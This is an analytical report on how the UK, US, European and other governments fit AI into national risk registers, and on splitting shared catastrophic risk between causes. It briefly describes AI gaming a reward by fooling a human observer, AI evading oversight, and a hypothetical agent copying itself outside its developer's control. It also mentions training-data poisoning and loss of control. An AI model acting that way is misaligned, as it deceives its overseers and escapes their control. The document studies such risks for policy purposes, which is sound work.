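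The entry for "digital resilience failure" may be the most relevant to AI accidents, although its title doesn't mention AI. Officials based it on the global IT outage of July 2024, which involved the security company CrowdStrike. In the scenario, communications, emergency services, transport and border control stop working. If thousands of organisations relied on the same AI model and it failed, the consequences could be very similar, and this entry would cover them.

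These entries name the target or the failure, and each score combines all the causes, so it doesn't show AI's share, as in the hypothetical attack on the electricity grid. Comparing editions doesn't help much, since a new entry has no earlier score. The rule requires risk owners to provide evidence about AI, but the public can't tell from the score how much AI added to the 5–25% for data centres.

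### Loss of control in DSIT's register

According to Parallel Parliament, the MP Iqbal Mohamed asked in February 2026 whether the next edition of the national register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, a Cabinet Office minister, did not commit to including them. He said DSIT's register covered "the full spectrum of AI risks", including loss of control. He added that the government kept the national register under review so that it had the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning. The guide to the July edition still classes AI as a chronic risk, and its summary of new risks does not include loss of control.

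DSIT's register dates from 2023, when the department set up a Central AI Risk Function to identify and assess AI risks. It lists individual risks to national security, defence, the economy and society. In early 2024 an MP asked how many risks were on it. The government gave no number but said that publication would begin that spring (Parallel Parliament). By December 2024 the government had changed, and Lord Vallance, the former scientific adviser who had criticised the two-year outlook, was a minister. Answering another question about the register that month, he said that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" (Parallel Parliament).

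The staff of a specialist register can describe several kinds of loss of control without forcing them into a format designed for floods and explosions. They can also revise the scenarios as AI changes, without waiting for the next national edition. But these answers contain no scores, so nobody can use them to compare loss of control with a pandemic. Businesses and voluntary organisations, which the national register is meant to help, also need to know what they might have to cope with.

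### The case for an acute entry

Pressure to list AI as an acute risk has grown as official warnings have become more direct. Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026) records a January 2026 debate in which Lord Fairfax of Cameron quoted the head of MI5, Ken McCallum, on AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control". ControlAI, an organisation that works on the issue, helped Fairfax with the speech. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a report on the country's readiness for AI emergencies. According to Whittaker's summary in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, the think tank warned that major incidents, such as disruption to critical infrastructure, were becoming more likely as AI became more powerful and more widely used.

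One reason for caution is that nobody knows how likely loss of control is. A House of Lords Library briefing described the pathways to it as theoretical and their likelihood and impact as uncertain. In March 2026, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan set out the government's wider position, saying that it takes a "long-term, science-led approach" and that its AI Security Institute studies autonomous capabilities among other dangers (Parallel Parliament).

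Uncertainty alone is a weak reason to leave a risk off the grid, because officials already score a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, which has no set of past cases to count. The same subject can also have both chronic and acute entries in the register. Officials list changes in terrorism as a chronic risk and score terrorist attacks as acute risks, and they do the same with cyber threats and cyber attacks.

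An Australian study has tried applying the British method to AI. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports that 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five threats over five years. They put the chance of harm from loss of control at 10–20%, which would score 4 on the British scale, the same as a pandemic. They put the chance of harm from AI giving more people access to dangerous capabilities, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons, at 40–50%.

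The researchers concluded that loss of control was comparable to a pandemic in both likelihood and consequence, but the two likelihoods measure different things. The experts estimated the chance of any harm above a low threshold (more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in costs). The British pandemic score is the chance of a scenario in which up to half the population falls ill. A loss-of-control incident that cost $25 million would count towards the 10–20%, even though it would be far less severe than COVID-19. The study is stronger evidence that experts can quantify the risk of loss of control than that their estimates are accurate.

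A British entry would need a more specific scenario. For example, an AI agent might copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and disrupt bank payments for a week while engineers tried to remove it. This would be a discrete event with a measurable cost and an obvious need for an emergency response, so it would meet the government's definition of an acute risk. If people slowly handed decisions to AI systems and gradually lost the ability to reverse this, it would remain a chronic risk, even if it eventually did more harm.

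## How the United States and other countries assess AI among national risks

A United States government assessment covers AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid impacts. Its chapter on AI describes the technology mainly as an amplifier of other catastrophes.

### The 2022 Act

In December 2022, Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. The U.S. Code defines this as the risk of events that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". The Act defines existential risk more narrowly than Bostrom does, covering only human extinction, so a permanent worldwide dictatorship would count as a global catastrophe at most.

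The Act gives six examples of threats. Five are nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and collisions with asteroids or comets. The last is the danger from new technologies, whether "intentional or accidental". The definition doesn't name AI, but the last example is broad enough to cover all three ways AI could contribute to a catastrophe: misuse, which is intentional, and failure or loss of control, which could be accidental.

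Congress asked for a report within a year and another every ten years. Each must include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, a list of threats that includes very unlikely ones, and a forecast of whether the risk will rise or fall over the next ten years. The Department of Homeland Security published the first report in late October 2024, according to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), which made it about ten months late.

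### Why RAND called AI an amplifier

The first report was RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, by Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024). They reviewed unclassified research on all six threats for the department and FEMA, and their results don't necessarily reflect official opinion. They interpreted the last item on Congress's list, "emerging technologies", as AI and synthetic biology, then gave AI its own chapter and covered synthetic biology in the chapter on pandemics. So AI appears beside nuclear war partly because of Congress's list and partly because of how RAND divided that last item.

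The chapter's main argument is that AI differs from the other five threats because it has "no inherent kinetic or physical effect". An asteroid hits the ground and a pathogen makes people ill, but software harms people only through something else. Willis and colleagues compare AI to petrol poured on a fire. They describe two ways it could feed one:

- Someone who wants to cause a catastrophe uses AI to do it, or exploits a weakness that AI has introduced.
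- AI influences an important system in a way that conflicts with what people want.

Much of the chapter explains the second. AI developers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they train a system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grab a ball and rewarded it whenever a human observer thought it had succeeded. The system learned to hold the hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like grabbing. AI can also fail when conditions differ from those in its training, and an attacker can corrupt the data it learns from. Researchers have done this by tampering with only 0.1% of a dataset. Such errors can be hard to find, and fixing one may require retraining the whole system.

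Willis and colleagues suggest that AI could damage financial markets too quickly for anyone to intervene. Their example is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in a day in 2012 because of a fault in new trading software. They add that whether such a disruption became a global catastrophe would depend more on how fragile and connected the markets were than on any revolutionary ability of the AI.

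The physical-effect argument is reasonable for sorting hazards by how they kill people, but less convincing as a reason to deny AI its own entry. Malware has no physical effect of its own either, but the UN hazard list gives it a separate entry. War would also be hard to classify in a register based on final causes of death, because it kills through explosions, hunger and disease.

The argument is harder to apply to another outcome in the chapter, "human disempowerment", in which people lose the power to make important decisions. Willis and colleagues class this as an existing, slow-moving risk that AI amplifies. But none of the other five threats leads to a world run by machines, so if AI takes over decisions from people, it is hard to say what other hazard it has amplified.

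The chapter considered a takeover by highly capable AI and found "no compelling evidence" that it could happen within 30 years. It judged the likelihood over 100 years to be unknowable. It also said it was unclear how such a system would cause a catastrophe, even if people lost control of it. For the 30-year judgement, the chapter cites one source on AI consciousness and another on whether sudden jumps in the abilities of AI models are a "mirage". Neither helps much in estimating what a capable system might do if nobody could stop it. The chapter is also about systems like GPT-4, from before AI agents were in wide use, and its age matters more for AI than for a slow-changing risk such as supervolcanoes.

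RAND called AI an amplifier, but Willis and colleagues also thought there was inadequate evidence that its effect on other dangers would lead to global catastrophe in the same period. They judged an AI-caused environmental catastrophe about as likely as a human-caused one, "which seems high as it is". The chapter therefore gives much better support for claims about how AI would do harm than for claims about how much harm it would do.

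### Why RAND avoided probabilities

The U.S. Code calls for separate estimates of likelihood and consequences for the total risk and, "where reasonably feasible and credible", for each threat. It makes no such exception for the total risk, yet the main findings don't include an estimate of it.

Willis and colleagues give two reasons for not focusing on probabilities. First, evidence is lacking because AI is new, supereruptions are rare, and scientists don't fully understand extreme climate change. Structured expert estimates can sometimes make up for missing data, but the researchers thought they would probably fall short for risks this new or poorly understood. Second, the six threats arise in such different ways that the researchers thought ranking them by probability would hide more than it revealed. For each threat, they instead asked how it would happen, what harm it would do, what people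 could do about it, and how good the evidence was.

A total would have been difficult to produce. For example, published estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century range from negligible to over 80%, and any sum that included that range would be of very little use to Congress.

But leaving out the numbers has a drawback, because the threats with the best evidence are among the least likely. The assessment puts the chance of a supereruption at 6.7 in 100,000 a year, or about 0.2% over 30 years. It also cites a study in which 80 participants put the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2050 at 5%, about 25 times higher. The 5% estimate is questionable because only 32 of the participants had expertise in AI, and many had a background in studying existential risk, a field that probably attracts people who already think the danger is large. But even if the estimate were ten times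 too high, an AI catastrophe would still be more likely than a supereruption.

Surveys of AI researchers are harder to use. In both 2016 and 2022, the median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. The median answer to a similar question in 2019 was 2%. "Long-run" has no end date, so nobody can convert these answers into a 30-year risk.

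The researchers warn elsewhere in the assessment that low confidence in an estimate doesn't mean the probability is low. The same warning applies to "no compelling evidence."

### One chart and an empty row

A chart in the summary compares the threats by how widely their effects would spread and how good the evidence is. It has separate ovals for "AI's effects on existing risks" and "unaligned artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a broad range of mental tasks but whose goals conflict with theirs. Willis and colleagues placed the ovals by judgement, so the distances between them have no numerical meaning. The division is still useful because it treats AI as both an amplifier and a separate hazard, and a reader can accept the evidence for one while doubting the other. Consistent with the chart, the closing chapter says that AI could pose "entirely unique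 new risks" in the longer term.

The assessment is less clear about whether the risk from AI is growing. A table of trends marks the risk as "increasing", but according to the text beside it, the uncertainty is too large to determine the change with any confidence.

The researchers also list what governments could do about each threat at four stages:

| Stage | AI | Severe pandemic |
|---|---|---|
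| Make it less likely | Develop safe systems; pause development until safety protocols exist | Reduce risky activities; vaccinate against the likeliest threats |
| Disrupt the way it causes harm | Human oversight, monitoring, the ability to undo changes | Tackle unsafe experiments, misuse of technology and damage to habitats |
| Make the effects less severe | (blank) | Preparedness measures, public confidence in institutions |
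| Respond and recover | "Not applicable" | Faster development of medical countermeasures, better strategic communications |

Willis and colleagues explain the "not applicable" entry by saying that AI could lead to catastrophe in too many undefined ways for a review of recovery to be practical. This fits badly with their view of AI as an amplifier. If someone uses AI to start a pandemic, the country needs the medical countermeasures in the right-hand column. If AI contributes to a nuclear war, the food stockpiles that the assessment recommends for nuclear war would help. The explanation makes sense only for AI as a separate hazard. Even then it goes too far, since the closing chapter recommends measures that work against many threats, such as stronger civil defence, because they offer some protection from surprises.

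FEMA, which helped commission the work, is mainly an emergency agency. A FEMA planner who read only the AI column would find no actions to take after a disaster began.

For response, the Act requires a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophe. Planners must assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are barely working and that the military can't do much to help, but they don't have to assume a particular cause. A plan that met those conditions would be useful after an AI-assisted attack on the grid or a loss of control, however the event was classified. The Act sets no date for adding the strategy to federal plans, however, and the deadline for testing it in a national exercise runs from the day it is added.

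### American policy since the assessment

Later federal work has concentrated on infrastructure and cyber attacks. In December 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined assessments of the risks that AI poses to sectors such as water and energy. It found that the Department of Homeland Security's guidance hadn't led agencies to fully measure how much harm an attack could do or how likely one was. This problem differs from RAND's because an agency that oversees water companies can at least work out how many people would lose their supply, while estimating the chance of an AI takeover may be beyond anyone at present.

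*Executive Order 14239*, which President Trump signed in March 2025, says that states, local governments and individuals are best placed to own and manage preparedness. It also calls for a National Risk Register. According to a memo by the House Republican Policy Committee, the register should quantify "natural and malign risks to our national infrastructure".

This would be the closest American equivalent to Britain's register, but its scope may not suit AI. An attack that uses AI fits because it is malign, but if a grid operator's own AI shuts down power stations by mistake, the cause is neither natural nor malign. The same is true of loss of control, unless officials decide that an AI system can be malign without a person directing it. The focus on national infrastructure also leaves no clear place for a global catastrophe that begins elsewhere.

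The White House's *National Resilience Strategy*, published in June 2026, still describes the register as something to be implemented. The strategy rejects the "all-hazards" approach, in which governments prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, saying it has "reached the limit of its utility". It calls for risk estimates based on realistic assessments "rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". The strategy presents AI only as an asset, promising to build more of it and to use trustworthy American systems.

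The strategy directs officials to avoid fantastical scenarios but doesn't specify which ones it means. An official could easily include unaligned AI, since RAND called the idea a matter of "thought exercises". Avoiding extreme scenarios conflicts with the 2022 Act, which still requires a list of catastrophic threats that includes very unlikely ones, with the next report due by December 2033. Dropping the all-hazards approach is a particular problem for AI, because general preparations are most valuable when nobody knows how a disaster will start.

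The White House addressed the dangers of AI in a separate order the same month, Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order presents AI as both a strategic asset and an "emerging attack vector", or route for attacks. The order requires agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled risks. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), developers of certain advanced models can also choose to give the government access before release, so that officials can assess the models for cybersecurity and national security.

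The June order treats AI as an amplifier of cyber attacks, which doesn't require a likelihood score. Testing a model before its release could reveal dangers in several risk categories, but a minister or governor couldn't tell from the results how the risk from AI compares with the risk from a hurricane.

The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* describes a proposal by the administration to transfer core work on protecting infrastructure from the federal government to the states. States can prepare for a long power cut whatever its cause, but few would have the staff to judge whether a new AI model made one more likely.

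### Norway, Switzerland, Canada and the European Union

Elsewhere, where officials place AI among national risks depends heavily on the kind of document they are writing. The table compares RAND's assessment with four others. The European Union (EU) document is a set of legal duties for AI developers rather than a risk register in the usual sense.

| Assessment | Where AI appears | How it handles cascades | Any global scenario? |
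|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Own chapter, mainly as an amplifier | Describes interactions between threats without scoring them | Yes, including nuclear war |
| Norway, 2019 | No AI scenario among 25 | Includes follow-on events in each scenario's consequences | A pandemic, with harm counted in Norway |
| Switzerland, 2020 | No AI entry among 44 hazards | Includes knock-on damage in each scenario's total | A pandemic, with harm counted in Switzerland |
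| Canada, 2024 foresight study | Own entry | Describes how one disruption could lead to others | Yes, a world war |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Four kinds of risk from AI models | Mentions chain reactions without scoring them | No set scenario; the legal test is the effect on the EU |

Norway's Directorate for Civil Protection analysed 25 crisis scenarios in detail, including a landslide, a pandemic and a cyber attack on communications. For each one, it worked out which other failures would follow and added their harm to that of the original scenario. This method works well for tracing a cascade from a chosen trigger, but it has no obvious way to show that AI has made several triggers more likely at the same time.

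Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection estimated the frequency and monetary damage of accidents and natural hazards. For deliberate attacks, it rated how plausible each scenario was because it didn't think it could estimate a frequency. Plausibility ratings could also be used for AI, as a middle course between RAND's reluctance to give probabilities and Britain's percentage bands. They would rank the scenarios, but they couldn't be multiplied by a number of deaths to estimate expected deaths.

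The absence of AI from these two lists is weak evidence of how either country assesses it now, because both were published before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Canada offers a better comparison because it produced two documents a year apart. Public Safety Canada's first National Risk Profile, published in 2023, covered earthquakes, wildfires and floods, and had no entry for AI. In 2024 Policy Horizons Canada, the federal government's foresight organisation, published *Disruptions on the Horizon*, a study of 35 possible disruptions. One of these, "Artificial intelligence runs wild", in which AI spreads faster than society can adapt, ranked in the top ten for likelihood and impact combined.

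The organisations' different jobs help explain that difference, which the date and country cannot. Public Safety Canada was helping people prepare for disasters already familiar in Canada, while Policy Horizons was looking for changes that might catch the government unprepared. "AI runs wild" is also too loose a description for an emergency planner to use. It specifies no start, place or particular victims, and in British terms it would be a chronic risk.

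A longer time horizon makes it easier to include AI in a risk assessment, but it doesn't determine whether AI is treated as a separate hazard or an amplifier. RAND looked 30 years ahead, compared with two to five years for the British register, and still treated AI mainly as an amplifier.

Legal mandates explain more of the difference between governments' approaches. Congress asked about emerging technologies, so the American assessment had to cover AI even though the researchers thought the evidence was poor. The EU's AI Act regulates AI models, so risk assessment under the Act starts with a model and the harm it could do. The code of practice that accompanies the Act names four risks for developers of the most capable models to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The first two are older hazards that AI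 could amplify, and loss of control is the usual example of a separate hazard. The code doesn't have to classify risks as amplified or separate, because the same developer is responsible for all four.

Governments can't easily avoid choosing between the two views in a national risk register, because each entry needs a department responsible for it. A health ministry can be responsible for pandemics and an energy ministry for power cuts, but loss of control over AI fits neither, which helps explain why Britain left it with its technology department. In the United States, Congress gave the whole assessment to officials responsible for homeland security and emergencies. But most of the measures that RAND recommended for AI, such as safer design and monitoring after release, depend on the companies that build it and the organisations that use it.

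## Dividing a shared risk without counting it twice

If AI makes a pandemic more likely, anyone adding up catastrophic risks must decide whether to count the extra risk under AI, under pandemics, or partly under each. Counting it in full under both makes the total too high. Counting it only under pandemics can make AI look like a minor danger even when it has doubled the total. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem, because most diseases have several causes.

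### Ord's risk factors

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord separates existential risks from existential risk factors. An asteroid impact is an existential risk because it could end humanity's future by itself. EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines a risk factor as anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe. A security factor is anything that decreases that probability. Ord's main example of a risk factor is war between great powers. Such a war might leave most people alive, but it could lead governments to build more dangerous weapons and stop cooperating against other threats.

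Ord's measure of a risk factor is a subtraction:

contribution = total risk as things stand − total risk with the factor at its lowest level

For war between great powers, the lowest level is a century with no such war. Ord guessed that this would remove about a tenth of the existential risk over the next 100 years. He put the total risk at one in six, so war between great powers contributes about 1.7 percentage points, far more than the 0.1 points he gave to nuclear war as a separate risk. Adding the two figures would count some of the risk twice, because a war between great powers could also be a nuclear war.

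The same formula works for AI, whether it kills people directly or through another hazard.

### A worked example

The figures below are invented. They give the yearly chance of a global catastrophe, and for simplicity every catastrophe is equally bad.

| Cause | Without AI | With AI | Added by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.4 points |
| Nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.2 points |
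| Infrastructure failure | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.3 points |
| AI alone | 0% | 0.1% | 0.1 points |
| Total | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0 point |

"AI alone" means a catastrophe that involves none of the other three hazards. The totals don't adjust for the small chance of two catastrophes in the same year. If the causes were independent, the exact total with AI would be 1.99%.

If only the direct part counts, AI accounts for 0.1 of the 2.0 percentage points of risk, or 5%. Under Ord's formula it accounts for 1.0 point, or 50%, because half the risk would disappear if AI did. Two people could therefore agree on every number in the table and still report shares that differ by a factor of ten.

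We can apply the same formula to the other causes. Without pandemics, the total would fall from 2.0% to 1.4%, so pandemics account for 30% of the risk. Nuclear war accounts for 35% and infrastructure failure for 30%. With AI's 50%, the four shares add up to 145%.

### Why the shares exceed 100%

Epidemiologists call this kind of share an attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would not have happened without a given cause. In the earlier example of an attack on the electricity grid, AI raised the chance of success from 1.5% to 4.5%, so AI's attributable fraction was 3 ÷ 4.5, or 67%.

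Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, explain why such fractions can add up to more than 100%. In their model, a "sufficient cause" is a set of conditions that together produce a case of disease, and each condition is a "component cause". Removing any one component would prevent that case, so the case counts in full toward every component's fraction.

Phenylketonuria is a good example. People who inherit it cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance found in most protein, and it can build up and damage the brain. The damage requires both the inherited condition and an ordinary diet, and doctors prevent it by changing the diet. So nearly 100% of the damage is attributable to genes and nearly 100% to food. Both figures are correct and useful for finding ways to prevent the damage, but they should not be treated as shares of a total because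 they cover the same damage.

Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions* notes a debate about whether the fractions from a single statistical model can add to more than 100%. In the worked example, the surplus comes from the 0.9 points of risk that AI adds through the other three hazards. Removing either AI or the hazard involved would eliminate this risk, so the calculation counts it once under AI and again under the hazard. The extra 45% is 0.9 ÷ 2.0.

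In Rothman and Greenland's model, the strength of a component cause also depends on how common the causes it acts with are. Suppose better vaccines halve the pandemic risk in both columns, to 0.1% without AI and 0.3% with it. AI's total contribution falls from 1.0 percentage point to 0.8, although AI hasn't changed. An estimate of "the risk from AI" therefore depends partly on how well the world has prepared for other hazards.

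### The Shapley value

If the shares have to add up to 100%, analysts have to divide the joint risk among its causes. The best-known method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of a joint project. It adds the causes one at a time, credits each with the resulting increase in total risk, and averages each cause's credit over every possible order.

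If pandemics are counted first, they account for 0.2 points of risk, and AI then adds 0.4. If AI is counted first, it adds nothing, because there are no pandemics yet for it to worsen, and pandemics then add the full 0.6. Averaging the two orders gives AI 0.2 points and pandemics 0.4. Each therefore gets half of the 0.4-point joint part, and pandemics also keep the 0.2 points they cause alone.

AI also gets 0.1 points from nuclear war, 0.15 from infrastructure failure and the whole 0.1 from AI alone. That brings its share to 0.55 points, or 27.5% of the total.

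| Cause | Joint part goes to the other hazard | Share that removal would eliminate | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Pandemic | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Nuclear war | 35% | 35% | 30% |
| Infrastructure failure | 30% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Sum | 100% | 145% | 100% |

AI ranks last in the first column of figures and first in the second. Under the Shapley value it ranks second, behind nuclear war.

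The Shapley value treats causes evenly, but the shares it assigns depend on which causes are listed. Suppose someone adds "hostile groups" to the list, and none of the 0.4 points of extra pandemic risk would exist without them. That part now has three causes instead of two, so AI gets a third of it instead of half, and AI's overall share drops from 27.5% to about 24% even though the risk itself hasn't changed.

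The 27.5% figure is also hard to interpret in practice, because no available action would reduce the risk by that amount. Removing AI would halve the risk, and preventing only the catastrophes that AI causes alone would cut it by 5%. The Shapley value is reasonable for a pie chart, but the removal share is more informative for most decisions, provided that nobody adds it to the removal shares of other hazards.

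A risk register can avoid double counting without dividing the shared risk between entries. It can list pandemics at 0.6% and AI alone at 0.1%, then note beside the pandemic entry that 0.4 of the 0.6 percentage points depend on AI. The total includes each catastrophe once, and readers can still see AI's contribution.

### Ord's table

Published estimates seldom come with a rule for dividing joint risks, so the rule has to be worked out from the wording. Ord's estimates cover existential catastrophe over 100 years:

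- unaligned AI: 10%
- engineered pandemics: 3.3%
- nuclear war: 0.1%
- all sources together: 16.7%.

Dividing the first figure by the last gives AI 60% of the total. But Ord's entry covers only *unaligned* AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with ours. If terrorists used an obedient AI to design a pathogen, the catastrophe would fit better under engineered pandemics. If an unaligned AI designed and released the pathogen itself, the catastrophe would fit under both headings, though "unaligned AI" seems more natural.

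The 60% is therefore not the share of risk that would disappear without AI. If half of Ord's engineered-pandemic risk depended on people using AI, removing AI would eliminate about 70% of the total risk. Readers can't check that assumption against Ord's table, because it doesn't divide engineered pandemics by the tools their makers would use.

The uncertainty in the estimates is much larger than this adjustment. Ord warned that each one could easily be three times too high or too low, which gives a range of about 3% to 30% for AI. Other researchers' estimates differ from his by even more. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) contrasts Ord's one in 30 for engineered pandemics with a 2017 paper that called the likelihood of extinction from a biological weapon "extremely low". Ord's figure covers more than extinction, which may explain some of the gap but probably not most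 of it.

ÓhÉigeartaigh's review also suggests that joint causes are normal at this scale. It describes three ways AI could lead to a global catastrophe. Two are indirect, through war and through faster progress in sciences such as biology. The third is loss of control, which the review links most directly to extinction. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks the most plausible extinction scenarios involving pathogens may combine one or more diseases with other factors. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors but make it much harder for them to deal with the next threat.

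Adding probabilities also assumes that the outcomes are similarly bad. EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains that this assumption is usually reasonable for existential catastrophes, since each destroys nearly all of humanity's potential. It is less reasonable for global catastrophes, where one event may kill a tenth of humanity and another half.

### The forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in earlier contests. Participants made individual forecasts, discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds.

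Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median estimates for events by 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of humanity dies within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people remain.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
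| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the above | 7.98% | 0.47% |
| Total risk, as a separate question | 9.05% | 1% |

The last two rows allow a rough check for double counting. If forecasters had counted many of the same deaths under two headings, the sum might exceed the total. But the total is higher than the sum in both columns, and about twice as high for extinction.

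That doesn't rule out an overlap, because the total also includes causes missing from the table, such as climate change and conventional war. If those other causes came to 2%, for example, the listed causes could overlap by 0.93 percentage points and the total would still be 9.05%. Medians also don't have to add up, even when each person's forecasts do, because a different person may be in the middle for each question.

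The tournament asked forecasters how likely AI was to "cause" extinction. Teams explaining how this could happen mentioned biological weapons, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. One team wrote that risk could come from AI "used in areas with existing catastrophic risks", such as war and pathogens. So at least some forecasters counted deaths from a pathogen toward AI risk if AI was responsible for its release.

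The same deaths could also be counted under engineered pathogens. The institute asked about these pathogens in a separate survey and did not collect written explanations, because it worried that discussion might produce dangerous ideas, so there is no record of how respondents classified a pathogen designed by AI.

A different set of questions may have left out such an event altogether. In *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, Williams points to an oddity in the biology experts' answers. Their median estimate for a catastrophe from an engineered pathogen was 3%, but when the tournament asked how many times states, and separately non-state actors, would kill at least 100,000 people with biological weapons by 2050, their median answer to each question was zero. Williams suggests the experts may have been thinking of routes these questions missed, such as an AI deliberately releasing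 a pathogen. The tournament defined a "non-state actor" as an individual, group or organisation, and an AI acting alone may not count as any of these.

Other explanations are possible, because the 3% covers the whole century while the biological-weapons questions stop at 2050, and only seven biology experts completed the later survey. Still, a single AI-made pandemic could count under two headings in one part of the tournament and under neither in another.

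The AI experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 12% and of extinction from AI at 3%, much higher than the superforecasters did. Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, give the experts' totals as 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction. Those totals come from all the experts in the project, while the AI figures come only from those who specialised in AI, so dividing the AI figures by the totals would mix two groups.

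### Two-thirds of the risk, or a third

The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked about AI's share more directly. In a May and June 2026 survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it asked AI experts for the probability of a catastrophe from any cause and of one caused by AI, using the tournament's 10% threshold for deaths. The experts answered for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

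With rapid progress, the experts' median estimates of the risk by 2100 were 10% for an AI catastrophe and 15% for a catastrophe from any cause. The institute also calculated AI's share of the total risk for each expert, which is better than dividing one median by another. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress.

The experts' explanations show that they disagreed about what to count as AI risk, as well as about facts. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share saw the other dangers as substantial on their own. In the worked example, the first group would count all 1.0 points that depend on AI, and perhaps also a nuclear war in which generals used AI but which would have happened without it. The second group might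 count little more than the 0.1.

The wording could have pushed people either way. The institute's summary refers to a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" in one place and an "AI-related" catastrophe in others. A pandemic that began with a terrorist asking an AI for advice is AI-related, but many people would say that the terrorist caused it. The 67% is good evidence that these experts see AI as central to future catastrophes if progress is rapid, but much weaker evidence of how much risk would disappear without AI, because they were asked a different question.

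The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about smaller disasters, in which AI leads to at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050. Forecasters most often expected it to come from cyber attacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. A national risk register would already have a heading for most of these events. In another survey, the institute asked about human-caused epidemics. The median expert's estimate of the yearly chance of one rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI gained certain capabilities.

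### What "p(doom)" includes

Many of the best-known figures are individuals' personal estimates of the chance that AI leads to disaster, often called "p(doom)". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hubinger specified an outcome and a period, but the meaning of "doom" varies. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* explains that some people use it for extinction alone, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

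Estimates of p(doom) usually include all the risk that AI contributes. The routes Axios describes include AI acting alone and people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. Someone who added a typical p(doom) to a separate estimate for engineered pandemics would probably count some of the same deaths twice.

In the survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as extinction. These figures have a similar limit, because "lead to" covers both a direct attack by AI and a war that AI helped to start.

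*Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* puts the chance of a catastrophe related to artificial general intelligence at 26.0%, with 9.1 points from loss of control and 16.9 from everything else. A register that counted only loss of control would record about a third of the total. For catastrophes from which humanity could never recover, the split is almost even, at 5.7 and 6.0 points. These figures are the authors' own judgements, and the decimal places suggest more precision than anyone has. But more forecasters should divide their estimates this way, so that readers can choose whether to add the part that doesn't come from loss of control to their totals for other hazards.

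### The missing world without AI

All the removal shares depend on the "without AI" column, which is the weakest part of the method. Smoking has an obvious lowest level, and researchers can study people who have never smoked. For AI, the lowest level could mean a world where nobody invented machine learning, or one where development stopped today. The first world would differ from ours in so many ways that its risk of nuclear war is hard to estimate.

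The choice of baseline can change the answer substantially. Suppose that in the worked example AI stopped improving today and the total risk settled at 1.25%. Future progress would then account for 0.75 of the 2.0 percentage points, or 37.5%, compared with 50% for AI as a whole. Either figure could be reported as "AI's share of catastrophic risk".

Historical rates can fill in part of the missing column. When the tournament's forecasters estimated the risk from natural pathogens, they often started from the rate of past epidemics that killed more than 1% of humanity. Most teams put that rate at 0.3–0.35% a year, which would imply a 20–24% chance of another by 2100. Most forecasters went lower because medicine has improved. The past is a much poorer guide to engineered pandemics, and it includes nothing comparable to an AI catastrophe.

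The 2026 survey avoids the problem by comparing slow and rapid AI progress, both of which people can imagine. The median forecast for an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 is 2% under slow progress and 10% under rapid progress. This is probably the most useful comparison available, since governments may be able to affect the speed of AI development but cannot undo its invention.

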